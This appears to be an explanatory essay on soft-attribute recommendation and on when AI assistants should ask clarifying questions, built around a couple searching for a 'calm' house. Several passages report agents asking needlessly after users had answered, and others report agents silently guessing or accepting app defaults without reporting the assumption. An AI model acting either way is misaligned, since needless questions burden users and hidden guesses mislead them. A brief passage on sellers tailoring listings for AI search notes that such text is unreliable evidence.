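Many recommenders use ratings to learn a list of numbers for each item. Items that the same people like get similar numbers. The model has no labels for which films are funny, but if funniness affects what people like, the numbers should vary with it. The direction in which they vary with funniness is called a *concept activation vector*. *Discovering Personalized Semantics for Soft Attributes in Recommender Systems* (Göpfert, Haig and colleagues, 2022) uses such vectors to score how strongly a word applies to each item. The method comes from research on image classifiers, where it can test whether a program that recognises zebras has learned about stripes.

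If *x* is the item's list of numbers and *w* is the direction for the word, the score multiplies them entry by entry and adds up the results:

> score = w · x = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …

Suppose a model uses two numbers per home and the direction for "calm" is (0.8, −0.5). A home at (0.9, 0.2) scores 0.72 − 0.10 = 0.62, and a home at (0.4, 0.7) scores 0.32 − 0.35 = −0.03, so the first ranks as calmer. The models in the study used between 25 and 128 numbers.

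To find *w*, the training program takes pairs of films tagged by the same person, one as "funny" and the other only with different words. It adjusts *w* to make the first film in each pair score higher, by reducing the sum of log(1 + e^−(difference in score)) over all pairs. On MovieLens, a public collection of film ratings and tags, the resulting values of *w* put about 80% of new pairs in the right order. The researchers also tested the method on an invented tag for films released in odd-numbered years, which should be unrelated to taste. It ordered 50.5% of those pairs correctly, no better than guessing, so the method appears to work only for words connected with what people like.

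A straight direction can only represent a preference for as much of a quality as possible, or as little, so it can't represent a buyer who likes a quiet street but finds a silent one bleak. Göpfert and colleagues addressed this by looking for the direction in an earlier layer of the neural network, before the model reduces each item to its final numbers, which raised the 80% to 82%.

The method treats two kinds of disagreement about a word differently. In *subjectivity of degree*, people rank the items in the same order but set different thresholds for the word. The nurse needs a bedroom on a street below about 60 decibels, while a heavier sleeper might call 64 quiet. The system can keep one direction for "quiet" and give each person a threshold, applying the word when *w · x* is at or above that person's threshold. A few questions such as "Is this one quiet enough?" would locate it.

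*Subjectivity of sense* means that people order the items differently because they mean different things by the same word. The nurse means quiet by "calm" and her husband means privacy, so changing the threshold won't reconcile their rankings. For such words, the program divides users into groups and learns a direction for each group. It then moves each user to the group whose direction best fits their tags, and repeats both steps until the groups stop changing. To check that this finds real senses, the researchers merged the tags "zombies", "ghosts" and "vampires" into one tag, "monsters", and let each user keep only one of the three meanings. Splitting users into groups raised accuracy from 72% to 89% on "monsters", but only from 79% to 83% on the ordinary tag "horror".

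The gain also appeared with Balog and colleagues' raters. When trained on the raters' comparisons, the method scored 0.523 with a single direction per word and between 0.667 and 0.672 with several senses per word, which means it put about 83% of pairs in the right order. It found about four senses per word on average. Some of that gain may come from fitting noise, which extra senses make easier. In a related test, the researchers assigned each rater the sense that best matched the same rankings they then used to score the method.

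This method is hard to use for the couple's search because it assumes each user has one sense of a word, but a couple who share an account have two. The system would learn a blend that suits neither. Houses also don't stay on the market long enough to collect thousands of ratings each. A property site would have to derive its numbers largely from descriptions and photographs, so its direction for "calm" would depend on how sellers present calm houses.

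### Asking about items or about words

A system with a direction for each word can use the word in a question. It can show someone five films and ask whether they want something funnier, or ask which of the five they prefer. Biyik, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Preference Elicitation with Soft Attributes in Interactive Recommendation*, compared these with a third kind of question, in which the person picks a favourite and then says whether they want more or less of some quality than it has. Their program chose questions by their *value of information*, the expected improvement in a decision from learning something first. It estimated how good its best recommendation would be after each possible answer, and compared the average with how good its current best recommendation was.

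On MovieLens, the combined question produced rankings 10–20% better than asking about items alone. Asking only about words did worst. The researchers attribute this to preferences that have no tag but that a choice between items can still reveal. In a separate simulation, questions about words did about as well as the others at first, then stopped helping because the system had only five words to ask about. Programs also ranked items better when they treated the learned direction for a word's meaning as uncertain rather than exact.

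These experiments used simulated people who answered according to the researchers' own model, so real buyers may be less consistent. Still, the result suggests that the couple's assistant could show them five houses, ask each of them which looks calmest, and only then ask whether they want somewhere quieter than that.

### Scoring with language models

A language model can do much of this scoring without ratings or hand-picked markers, because it has already learned roughly what "calm" means. One approach is to have it write the scoring rule. In *Let Me Clarify*, Holter, Sevastjanova and colleagues (2026) describe AttriFy, a system that turns a phrase such as "takes a clear stance" into a short Python program that scores every text in a collection. They tried it on school essays, but a property site could do the same with listings.

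AttriFy first estimates how many meanings the phrase could have. A language model writes ten ways to check it, and the system scores how much the ten differ, from 0 to 100. At 65 or above, AttriFy only asks questions, because any program would rest on too many guesses. Below that, it proposes a program, which the user can accept, reject or refine. The estimates matched people's ratings of 50 descriptions fairly well, with a correlation of 0.74, but they don't measure whether the answer to a question would change the search results. If "calm" has six possible meanings but the same three houses come top on all six, there is no need to ask which one the user means, and Biyik and colleagues' measure would show this.

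The programs were crude. Holter and colleagues had 32 people build criteria with AttriFy and with an ordinary chat interface, and the participants accepted about nine in ten of the criteria that either one proposed. When the researchers ran the programs on 200 essays, they found that 63% of the programs relied on fixed lists of words and another 26% on surface statistics. They also found that 38% of the programs gave more than half the essays a score of zero. One participant described the system's "fundamental absence of taste". A word list for "calm" would give a silent house a score of zero if the seller wrote only about the new boiler, and a buyer who had approved the list would have no reason to suspect it.

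This weakness comes partly from the design, since the researchers wanted rules that users could inspect. An assistant can instead use a model to score each house directly from its description and photographs. This model can detect that the bedroom faces a courtyard, which a word list would miss. But its scores are harder to inspect and need testing against people's judgements.

The figures that property companies give the press don't do this. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), users of the chatbot on the rental site RentCafe are twice as likely to click on a listing, and users of Apartments.com's chatbot request 144% more tours. Like Redfin's figures, these may mostly reflect how keen the users are.

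Balog and colleagues' sorting task would be a better test. A company could ask recent buyers to use one of the ten or so homes they toured as an anchor and sort the others as less calm, about as calm or calmer. It could then check how many pairs of homes its assistant had put in the same order as the buyers did.

### When the seller writes the evidence

These methods can only be as good as the material they score, which for a house is mostly the seller's advertisement. Sellers have long called houses "serene", and AI search gives them another reason to. In *Property descriptions are your new AI discovery tool*, a column for estate agents, Palmquist (2026) argues that descriptions matter again because AI systems read them when deciding what to show. Bond (2026), writing about renters who search with chatbots, mentions a Philadelphia property management company that changed its website to promote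 its properties.

A match on "serene" may be only weak evidence that a house is on a quiet street. Suppose 40 of every 100 houses are on quiet streets, and sellers use the word for 30% of the quiet houses and 20% of the noisy ones. The word then describes 12 quiet houses and 12 noisy ones, so a match raises the chance of a quiet street only from 40% to 50%. If sellers learn that the word attracts buyers and start using it for 60% of both kinds, a match leaves the chance at 40%.

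Specific claims are more reliable than adjectives because a seller who lies about triple glazing risks being caught at the first visit, while nobody can disprove "serene". An assistant should therefore give more weight to "bedroom at the rear" than to "tranquil haven". Photographs need similar caution because the seller chooses the time of day, the lens and what to leave out. A vision model's brightness score may reflect those choices rather than the light in the house.

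Other evidence is harder for a seller to shape:

| Evidence | Who controls it | What it can tell the couple | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listing text | Seller | Specific features, such as glazing | Most faults |
| Photographs | Seller | Window size, clutter, some views | Other times of day, anything outside the frame |
| Noise map | Usually a public agency | Typical noise from traffic | Neighbours, dogs, sound insulation |
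| Sun angles | Nobody | When direct sun can reach a window | Trees, glass, depth of the room |
| Independent reviews | Tenants, owners or neighbours | Thin walls, noise at night | Most houses, which have no reviews |

The sun calculation is the most useful of these for "full of light". At noon the sun's height above the horizon is 90° minus the latitude, plus or minus up to 23.4° depending on the season. At 40° north, roughly Philadelphia's latitude, that gives 26.6° in midwinter and 73.4° in midsummer. If the living room faces south and the roof opposite rises 10 metres above the window, the roof will block the midwinter noon sun if it is closer than about 20 metres (10 ÷ tan 26.6°), but the midsummer noon sun only if it is within 3 metres. An assistant needs the direction of the window and the heights of nearby buildings, which it can often get from a floor plan and a map. The result is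 still a stand-in for "full of light", because a large north-facing window can fill a room with even light without ever getting direct sun.

Reviews come closest to describing what living somewhere is like, and they can cover things that no map records. A rental block or a common model of car may have hundreds. They are biased, since people with a grievance may be more likely to write, and a landlord can ask happy tenants to post. For a single house, the nearest equivalent is talking to the neighbours.

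An assistant should show these sources separately instead of blending them into one score for calm. If the description includes the word "serene" and the noise map shows 66 decibels for the street, the couple should see both. A developer can check how far an assistant depends on sales talk by removing the adjectives from every description and running the search again. If the shortlist changes a great deal, the assistant has been relying heavily on how the advertisements are worded.

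## The case for asking before searching

An assistant needs some information for the search that only the couple can give it. No listing, map or review records that one of them is a nurse who sleeps in the daytime, or whether by "town" they mean the station or the main street. Ha and Haddawy (2013), in *Problem-Focused Incremental Elicitation of Multi-Attribute Utility Models*, point out that a model of how the world works carries over fairly well from one problem to the next, but that what people want may differ every time. An assistant can reuse what it learns about a street's noise for every buyer who looks there, but what last week's buyers meant by "calm" may not be what this couple means.

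Answering a question also takes only a minute or two, while undoing a bad purchase could cost the couple $36,000 in the earlier illustration. The answer applies to every listing that comes up during a seven-month search. If the couple read the question together, the partner who didn't type the request has a chance to say that "calm" meant something else.

An assistant still has to choose which questions to ask. It could easily think of forty about a house, including some about details as minor as door handles. To choose among them, it needs to estimate how useful each answer would be.

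### What an answer is worth

Biyik and colleagues' film recommender chose between questions by their value of information. The same measure can settle whether to ask at all. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) traces the idea to papers by Lindley in 1956 and Howard in 1966. An answer has value only if it could change what the assistant does next. For a question put to the couple, the expected value of information (EVOI) is:

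> EVOI = Σ P(answer) × max E[U(shortlist) | answer] − max E[U(shortlist)]

U is how well a shortlist suits the couple, E averages that over the things they might mean, and max picks the shortlist with the highest average. The first part of the formula is the result the assistant can expect if it asks, and the second is the best it can expect without asking. It should ask when the difference outweighs the trouble of asking.

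Analysts call the expected gain from an answer that is certain to be right the value of perfect information. According to *A Graph-Theoretic Analysis of Information Value* (2013), receiving and using perfect information can never make the expected result worse. This is because a person who learns something useless can carry on as before. By this reasoning, a question is a mistake only when it takes too much time or effort, but the reasoning leaves out any effect that questions have on the people who answer them.

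Chajewska, Koller and Parr applied this reasoning to people's preferences in *Making Rational Decisions Using Adaptive Utility Elicitation* (2000). Soon afterwards, Boutilier treated a whole series of questions as a single decision problem, since each answer affects what is worth asking next. The best series is very hard to compute, so *Local Utility Elicitation in GAI Models* (2012) uses the common shortcut of choosing each question as though it were the last. It uses only yes-or-no questions.

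The couple's request can illustrate the calculation, using invented numbers. Suppose one meaning of "calm" will matter most to them in the end, and from their message alone the assistant gives quiet a probability of 0.7 and privacy 0.3. A shortlist that fits the meaning that matters most is worth 100 points, one that fits the other meaning is worth 40, and a mixed one is worth 85 in either case.

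| Shortlist | If they mean quiet (0.7) | If they mean privacy (0.3) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet houses | 100 | 40 | 82 |
| Private houses | 40 | 100 | 58 |
| Some of each | 85 | 85 | 85 |

If the assistant guesses that the buyer means quiet, the expected value is 0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × 40 = 82. Without asking, it does better to send a shortlist that covers both meanings, which is worth 85. If it asks and the answer is always right, it can always send a matching shortlist worth 100, so the question is worth 15 points. An assistant that ignored the mixed shortlist would compare 100 with 82 and overvalue the question at 18 points.

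Real answers are less reliable, partly because some buyers haven't yet worked out what they want. If the couple's answer is right 80% of the time, whichever meaning is true, they will answer "quiet" with probability 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.62. That answer raises the chance that they mean quiet to 0.56 ÷ 0.62, or about 90%, which makes a list of quiet houses worth 94.2. They will answer "privacy" with probability 0.38, but the chance that they mean it is only 0.24 ÷ 0.38, or 63%. A list of private houses would then be worth 77.9, so the assistant should still send the mixed list, worth 85. The average with asking is 0.62 × 94.2 + 0.38 × 85 = 90.7, so the question adds 5.7 points.

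Even after asking the couple what they mean, the assistant should hedge when they answer "privacy". If it took every answer literally, it would average only 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 40 = 88, which cuts the value of the question to 3. If the couple's answers were right less than about 56% of the time, the assistant would send the mixed list whatever they said, and the question would be worth nothing.

### When a question pays for itself

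To compare these points with the cost of asking, we can convert both to dollars. Suppose a mismatched shortlist of houses would leave the couple $6,000 worse off than a matching one, in wasted months and a less suitable home. That gap is 60 points, so each point is worth $100. If the same gap is worth $6 for the bedside lamp, each point is worth 10 cents. If answering takes two minutes and the couple value their time at $30 an hour, asking costs $1 in either case.

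Asking also helps less when the assistant is already confident. If it were 95% sure that they meant quiet, a list of quiet houses would be worth 97 points, and a perfect answer to its question would add only 3.

So does the chance to correct a mistake. Say that a couple who spot a mismatched list can have it redone, at a cost of 5 points in lost time. If they are sure to spot it, guessing "quiet" is worth 0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × 95 = 98.5, and the question adds only 1.5. If they spot it half the time, guessing is worth 90.25 and the question adds 9.75. (A mixed list that they can correct in the same way does slightly worse in both cases.)

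| Situation | Value of asking, in points | For the house | For the lamp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer always right | 15 | $1,500 | $1.50 |
| Answer right 80% of the time | 5.7 | $570 | $0.57 |
| Assistant already 95% sure | 3 | $300 | $0.30 |
| Couple sure to correct a bad list | 1.5 | $150 | $0.15 |
| Couple correct a bad list half the time | 9.75 | $975 | $0.98 |

If each question costs $1, the assistant should ask about the house in every row but about the lamp only in the first. The advice about the house would hold even if the dollar figures were off by a factor of ten.

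Many assistants follow a simpler rule and ask whenever their confidence falls below a fixed level. With a cut-off of 90%, the assistant would not ask in the third row, where the house question is still worth $300. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, object that such thresholds need tuning for each task and that existing approaches can ignore how much is at stake. They had agents weigh the expected gain from a question against the effort it demands of the user. In tests on the game of 20 Questions, medical diagnosis, flight booking and online shopping, this method matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative. Its advantage reached 1.36 points on their utility scale when questions demanded more effort.

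The burden of asking also varies. Ha and Haddawy warn against long questioning when little is at stake or time is short, and even people buying a house have limited patience for questions. Timing matters too, as *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* notes, drawing on research on interruptions. A couple who have just typed a request can answer right away, but an hour later one of them may be asleep before a shift, and the search has to wait for an answer.

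The assistant should be most ready to ask before steps that are hard to undo. It hardly needs to ask before reordering a shortlist, because the couple can see the new order and change it. It has more reason to ask before making an offer or applying a hard constraint. The couple will never see the houses that a constraint removes.

### How agents estimate the value

An assistant that receives the couple's message has to estimate for itself what they might mean, what they would reply to a question and how good the resulting search would be. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) describes a method called REVOIR, in which a language model makes all of these estimates. In a typical set-up, the model writes five interpretations of the request, scores how well each fits the conversation and drafts five possible questions.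 For each question, it predicts the user's reply under the different interpretations, updates the scores, drafts the answer or plan it would then give and rates that plan. It then subtracts a penalty for the words the user would have to read and write, and asks the best question only if it scores higher than acting at once.

The researchers tested this in a simulated kitchen, where an agent cooks for a user with hidden preferences such as non-dairy milk. Using Llama 3.1 70B and no examples of other users' preferences, REVOIR satisfied 49.5% of new users' preferences. This was about the same share as an agent that always asked, but REVOIR asked roughly one eleventh as many questions. With such examples, it satisfied 56.0%, compared with about 44% for a model trained specifically to ask questions in this task.

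REVOIR also takes corrections into account. In a separate test on ambiguous factual questions, users could reject an answer and say what was wrong with it. With corrections allowed, REVOIR asked fewer questions and needed fewer clarifications in total, counting the corrections, while every other method needed more. The users in these experiments were simulated, and REVOIR looks only one question ahead.

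*Information gain* is a more common measure. It is how much an answer reduces uncertainty about what the user wants, even if the answer wouldn't affect the choice. The uncertainty is measured as entropy, −Σ p log₂ p, in bits. The assistant's probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 for "calm" give 0.88 bits. If it has no idea whether the couple prefer a red or a blue front door, the uncertainty is 1 bit, so an assistant using information gain would ask about the door first. But the value of information for the door is close to zero, because the couple can repaint it in an afternoon. On the factual questions, an information-gain version of REVOIR and a method that asked until its uncertainty fell far enough were nearly as accurate as REVOIR, but with GPT-5.4 mini they asked 1.3 to 2.8 times as many questions.

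Developers still use information gain to train models, because they can calculate it from a model's own probabilities. Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, trained a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, to watch another agent at work and step in with a question after a search or other action. They rewarded each question by how much more probable the exchange made the user's true goal:

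> reward = log P(goal | conversation, question, answer) − log P(goal | conversation)

Both terms were divided by the length of the goal so that long goals didn't count for more. The model earned zero for staying silent and less than zero for a question that only made the conversation less clear. During training, the simulated user revealed details only when a question was specific, so the model could not succeed by asking "Can you tell me more?"

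Deng and colleagues tested the trained model on customer-service tasks for a shop and an airline, in which users gave vague instructions. It asked 1.2 questions per task and raised the average success rate of five agents from 23.6% to 27.3%. An untrained model more than four times as large asked 2.6 questions per task, and success fell slightly from 23.6% to 23.0%. The gains were small partly because vagueness caused few of the failures. One of the agents, Qwen3-8B, completed 15.4% of tasks with vague instructions, 17.8% when the trained model asked questions, and only 18% when it had the user's full intent from the start. Success fell or levelled off when the researchers allowed very many questions.

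### Learning when to ask and what to ask

A model can ask at the right time but still ask a question too vague to help. Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, give the example of a user who asks for a company's operating loss carryforward when the table lists figures for both 2018 and 2019. A prompted model asked for "more context", the user repeated the request, and the model gave a wrong number. A model trained with their method, CIGAsk, asked which period the user meant and answered correctly. Similarly, asking the couple "Would traffic noise or being overlooked bother you more?" is more specific than asking "What do you mean by calm?"

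CIGAsk rewards the content of a question by its *counterfactual information gain*. After the user replies, a scoring model estimates how likely the correct answer is given the conversation. It then repeats the estimate with the user's reply deleted:

> gain = log P(correct answer | conversation with the reply) − log P(correct answer | conversation without the reply)

If the reply raises the probability from 0.2 to 0.6, the gain is log 3, or about 1.1. The scoring model is a frozen copy, so the scoring standard stays fixed as the other model learns. A second reward governs when to ask. The model gains 0.3 for asking about an ambiguous request, and loses 0.3 for not asking about an ambiguous request or for asking about a clear one.

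The larger of the Qwen2.5 models trained this way was tested on 1,952 questions about financial tables. It asked for clarification on 87.3% of the ambiguous questions and 26.0% of the clear ones. With only a prompt, the same model asked more often about clear questions (41.0%) than ambiguous ones (32.9%). Both rewards were necessary. Without the reward for timing, the trained model asked about only 17.1% of the ambiguous questions. Without the reward for content, it still asked about 76.3% of them, but its answers after asking were worse.

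Asking for clarification on about a quarter of clear requests is more of a nuisance than it sounds, because only 16% of the questions in that dataset are ambiguous. If the test had the same mix, about 60% of CIGAsk's clarifying questions went to users whose request was already clear.

Both training methods also require a right answer that is known in advance. A table of company accounts provides one, but nothing similar exists for "calm", at least until the couple have lived somewhere for a while. A property site could use the homes that past buyers chose and were still happy with a year later, although those buyers chose only from the homes the site had shown them.

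Matsnev (2026), in *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, uses a prompt instead of training. An agent may be unsure because the request is vague or because many products look alike, and a single confidence score mixes the two. Before each action, the prompt has the agent rate its confidence in that action and, separately, how incomplete the request is, from 0 (fully specified) to 1 (missing critical details). The agent explains its incompleteness rating, and if that rating is 0.5 or more, it must ask the user for clarification.

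Matsnev tested this on a simulated online shop after removing details such as colour and material from half the requests. For all five models, the separate rating gave a better balance between catching vague requests and leaving complete ones alone. But GLM-4.7 asked for clarification on 82.9% of the vague requests, and GPT-5.1 on only 10.5%. Most of the requests GPT-5.1 asked about were complete.

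Compared with a single confidence score, the extra rating also lowered average success from 28.6% to 27.0% across all five models and five sets of tasks. On these shopping tasks, it lowered GPT-5.1's completion rate from 24.5% to 13.6% but raised GLM-4.7's from 11.2% to 19.0%. Matsnev found agents spending much of their reasoning on whether the request was complete and little on the task.

### Models detect ambiguity more often than they ask

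These methods exist because language models tend by default to answer rather than ask. Su and Cardie (2026), in *Knowing but Not Showing*, gave ten models 1,000 factual questions, 575 of them ambiguous, such as "Who was the president?" with no year. In one test the models responded to each question, and in another they judged whether it was ambiguous. Another model checked the responses from the first test for clarifying questions, counting them even when the response also contained an answer.

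| Model | Ambiguous questions judged ambiguous | Clear questions judged ambiguous | Ambiguous questions on which it asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 75.5% | 51.8% | 0.3% |
| GPT-4o | 80.3% | 61.9% | 0.5% |
| GPT-4 | 15.0% | 5.9% | 0.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 54.8% | 30.4% | 2.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 68.7% | 61.6% | 4.9% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 69.7% | 68.2% | 1.9% |

The other four models, GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1 mini and Qwen2.5-7B, each asked about fewer than 1% of the ambiguous questions. The main finding is the gap between the first and last columns, but the middle column weakens it. Qwen2.5-14B labeled clear questions ambiguous almost as often as ambiguous ones, so it could barely tell them apart. GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet could tell them apart somewhat but still hardly ever asked.

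Giving the models relevant passages from Wikipedia made most of them ask even less. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rate fell from 2.3% to 0.3%. Su and Cardie suspect that the models treat supporting text as a sign that the question is answerable. If shopping assistants behave the same way, one that searches before deciding whether to ask may find 200 plausible houses and never ask what the buyer means by "calm".

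*ClarifyMT-Bench* (Luo, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested ten models in longer conversations. It used 6,120 dialogues built from 1,020 ambiguous requests. The simulated users replied precisely, vaguely, off the point, inconsistently or wrongly, or refused to clarify. At each turn, the model had to choose whether to ask a clarifying question or answer. The models were GPT-4.1, o3, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.5, DeepSeek-V3 and R1, and two sizes each of Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1.

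One group of requests used subjective words without criteria, such as "Recommend a good movie", where "good" is similar to the couple's "calm". The models asked about 58.8% to 98.8% of these requests on the first turn. GPT-4.1, which asked about almost nothing in Su and Cardie's test, asked about 91.8%. The most likely reason is that this test explicitly offered asking as an option, so a developer may be able to get many more questions just by telling a model it can ask.

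The models did worse as conversations went on. By the third turn, GPT-4.1 made the right choice on 61.2% of the subjective requests and o3 on 30.9%. Luo and colleagues conclude that models ask too little, especially in longer conversations, but their figures also show models asking too much. Claude Sonnet 4.5 made the right choice in more than 90% of cases when users were vague, but in only 36.8% when they had replied precisely, which suggests that it kept asking after it had what it needed. Gemini 2.5 Flash was right in only 14.5% of cases when users refused to clarify. The models also asked better questions when a concrete detail was missing than when a preference was unstated.

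Su and Cardie blame the way companies train models, since human raters reward responses that look helpful and a direct answer looks more helpful than a question. They didn't test this explanation, but CIGAsk gives it some support. Li, Wu and Meng first trained their model on examples of clarifying conversations, but it never asked questions until the reinforcement stage rewarded it for asking.

More reasoning alone doesn't seem to help. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues found that GPT-5.4 mini asked very few questions at any reasoning setting above "low", and other recent reasoning models behaved similarly. The models seemed to use the extra effort to write a better answer to their own interpretation of the question.

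Larger recent models do better, although the evidence comes from a broader test. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on pairs of tasks that were identical except that one contained a reason to stop. A model could pass that task by either asking or refusing, so the results overstate how often models ask. On tasks that each model had completed in their clear form, GPT-5.5 held back 71.2% of the time when a necessary detail was removed, Claude Opus 4.7 73.0% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 76.1%. When the requested action was made ambiguous instead, the figures fell to 37.1%, 57.7% and 34.5%. These models therefore handled missing details more reliably than ambiguous wording, and a wish for something "calm" is ambiguous.

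None of these studies includes the GPT-6 models that ChatGPT now uses. Ptacek's figures from October suggest that ChatGPT asks questions far more often than the older models did in the laboratory, but it usually asks about budget. Asking the couple for the budget they have already typed would not change the shortlist, but it could change if they were asked whether their $600,000 has to cover repairs.

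## The case for inferring and getting on with the search

The couple delegated their search to save themselves work, and answering questions adds some back. An assistant can also fill many of the gaps in their message without asking. They didn't say whether they wanted to buy or rent, but their $600,000 limit implies buying. They didn't ask for a kitchen or a sound roof because everyone wants those. Even an assistant that asks many questions has to infer dozens of things like this, so the dispute is about the few gaps where a guess could plausibly be wrong.

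The assistant may be able to fill some of those too. If it can read the nurse's calendar, it can see that she works nights and infer that she probably sleeps in the daytime, so it can favour quiet streets without asking what "calm" means. If the couple have saved eleven listings on a property site and ten of them have gardens, they probably want a garden.

A first shortlist is also easy to revise. The couple can look through six houses in five minutes and reply that the second one is overlooked by neighbours. The assistant then learns that privacy matters to them, which they might not have thought to mention if asked.

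### When to act, ask or do nothing

*Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) sets out twelve principles for software in which either the user or the program can take the next step. Several favour inference. A program should consider the harm of bothering people needlessly, make its poor guesses easy to reject, and keep learning by watching the user. When it is unsure, it should do less but do it correctly.

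Horvitz's example was LookOut, a program that worked inside Microsoft Outlook. When someone opened an email, LookOut estimated from the text how likely they were to want to schedule something. It had learned this from about 1,000 messages, half of them relevant to a calendar. If the probability was low, it did nothing; if it was middling, it asked the user; and if it was high, it opened the calendar and filled in an appointment for the user to correct. When it couldn't work out the day, it showed the most likely week or month instead, so that even a wrong guess left the user near the right date.

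The boundaries between these responses come from expected utility. If *p* is the probability that the user wants an action, then:

> value of acting = p × u(act, wanted) + (1 − p) × u(act, not wanted)

The formulas for asking and for doing nothing have the same form, and the program picks the option with the highest value. This is simpler than a full value-of-information calculation because it uses a single number for how well asking turns out in each case.

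Suppose the assistant suspects that by "a place" the couple mean a house and not a flat. With invented utilities from 0 to 1, its options are:

| Option | They want only a house | They would take a flat |
|---|---|---|
| Leave out the flats | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| Ask | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Show both | 0.6 | 1.0 |

If the assistant is less than 25% sure that the buyer wants only a house, it should show both houses and flats, because 1.0 − 0.4*p* is then above 0.9, where *p* is the probability that the buyer wants only a house. If it is more than 87.5% sure, it should leave out the flats, because 0.2 + 0.8*p* is then above 0.9. In between, it should ask.

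Designers can remove the need for many questions by making wrong guesses easy to undo. If the assistant moves the flats to a second page instead of leaving them out, a wrong guess does little harm. Its utility might rise from 0.2 to 0.8, and the assistant should then act on its guess once it is 50% sure. Asking is now best only when the assistant is between 25% and 50% sure. If the nurse is asleep and the search would have to wait for her reply, the value of asking might also drop to 0.8. Asking is then never the best option, and the assistant should show both when it is less than 33% sure and move the flats when it is more than 33% sure.

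Horvitz let users set the two thresholds, which would suit buyers who dislike being questioned. But LookOut only had to estimate whether someone wanted to schedule something. An assistant searching for a house has to identify which of many things the couple left open before it can assign a probability to any of them.

### What a history can supply

Ning, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *iPrefBench*, tested whether current agents can judge when to infer a missing detail and when to ask for it. The agents worked on a simulated iPhone with 26 apps and received a log of 3,051 actions by its fictional owner, Jordan Avery. Each of the 130 tasks had details missing. For example, when Avery writes "book me my usual restaurant for tomorrow", past reservations show which restaurant that is, but only Avery knows the time and the number of guests.

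The researchers made every missing detail either recoverable from the log or "ask-only", meaning the agent could learn it only from Avery. Where possible, they gave ask-only details values that differed from the app's defaults, so an agent couldn't succeed by leaving the defaults alone. A language model played Avery and answered only what the agent asked. On average, a task depended on 1.98 recoverable details and 0.89 ask-only ones. The researchers chose that ratio, so it doesn't show how much people leave out of real requests.

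| Agent | Tasks fully correct | Recoverable details correct | Ask-only details correct | Ask-only details the agent asked about |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 47.7% | 76.3% | 51.3% | 44.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 39.2% | 74.2% | 41.5% | 25.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.2% | 69.2% | 40.1% | 23.9% |
| Kimi K3 | 36.2% | 73.0% | 39.3% | 15.9% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | 31.5% | 67.8% | 33.2% | 25.7% |
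| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 30.0% | 67.5% | 21.1% | 10.6% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 26.2% | 62.1% | 29.4% | 21.2% |

The agents were fairly good at inferring and poor at asking. The last column shows their recall on ask-only information, where even the best agent, Claude Opus 5, reached only 44.3%. Depending on the agent, 23% to 40% of their requests were wasted on things that were in the log, irrelevant or already requested. Some of their guesses were lucky, though. Kimi K3 asked about only 15.9% of the ask-only details but got 39.3% of them right, a large gap even though the two figures use different kinds of average.

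Ning and colleagues also read through failed runs by two of the agents. Sometimes an agent saw that a detail was missing and guessed anyway. Qwen3.8-27B often considered asking, then decided against it. In other cases the agent never noticed there was a choice to make. One agent, told to book a round trip but not given dates, accepted the dates the app had already filled in. This second kind of error would be worse for the couple. If a property site's search defaults to a ten-mile radius and the assistant never considers changing it, the assistant won't report the radius as an assumption.

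A longer history didn't solve this. With the 50 most relevant events from the log, Qwen3.8-27B got 63% of the recoverable details right, up from 35% with no history, and the rest of the log added nothing. But when given more of Avery's history, the model asked fewer necessary questions as well as fewer unnecessary ones, and its recall on ask-only details fell from 33.6% to 21.2%.

The researchers then made two agents look for gaps and ask about them before starting work. Claude Sonnet 5's share of tasks completed correctly rose from 39.2% to 53.8%, and its recall rose to 85.0%. The share of its requests that obtained new and necessary information fell from 60.4% to 42.5%, but it still sent only 1.37 messages containing questions per task, up from 0.24. That is a small burden for someone buying a house, so the result favours asking.

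House purchases also leave much less history than restaurant bookings, so a buyer has no "usual" house in the way that Avery had a "usual" restaurant. The couple's saved listings reflect what was on the market and within their budget as well as what they like. And people often move because their lives have changed, which is when old patterns are least reliable. The agents in iPrefBench made worse personal choices when Avery had recently broken a long habit, for example by switching from window to aisle seats, though only ten tasks tested this.

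### Rationing questions

If buyers have limited patience, an assistant should spend it on the questions that matter most. Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Less, Ask Better*, gave agents an *interruption budget*, a cap on the number of questions they could put to a user during a task. They also measured how much of the user's attention each question took:

> cost of a question = 1 + (1 − ease of reading ÷ 20) + (1 − value ÷ 10)

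A language model scored each question from 0 to 20 for ease of reading and from 0 to 10 for value. Higher scores lowered the question's penalty, which ranged from 1 to 3 units. For a high value score, the answer had to be necessary for the task, something the user could supply, and something the agent couldn't find in the conversation or look up. The couple have already stated their budget, so "What is your budget?" might score 20 for ease but 0 for value, giving a penalty of 2. "Does either of you need to sleep in the daytime?" might score 19 and 9, giving a penalty of 1.15.

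An agent didn't have to use its whole question budget. Once the budget ran out, the system blocked further questions and the agent had to carry on without the answers. Exchanges that the rules required, such as checking a customer's identity, didn't count toward the budget.

Zhang and colleagues tested eight models on customer service for a shop, an airline and a telecoms company, and on an online shopping task. Simulated users gave details only when asked. With no cap on questions, the agents asked 2.84 per session and scored 49.4 out of 100 on the tasks.

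| Questions allowed | Reduction in attention cost | Points lost on the tasks | Share of the benefit of asking that remained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 36% | 2.8 | 80% |
| 2 | 52% | 4.0 | 71% |
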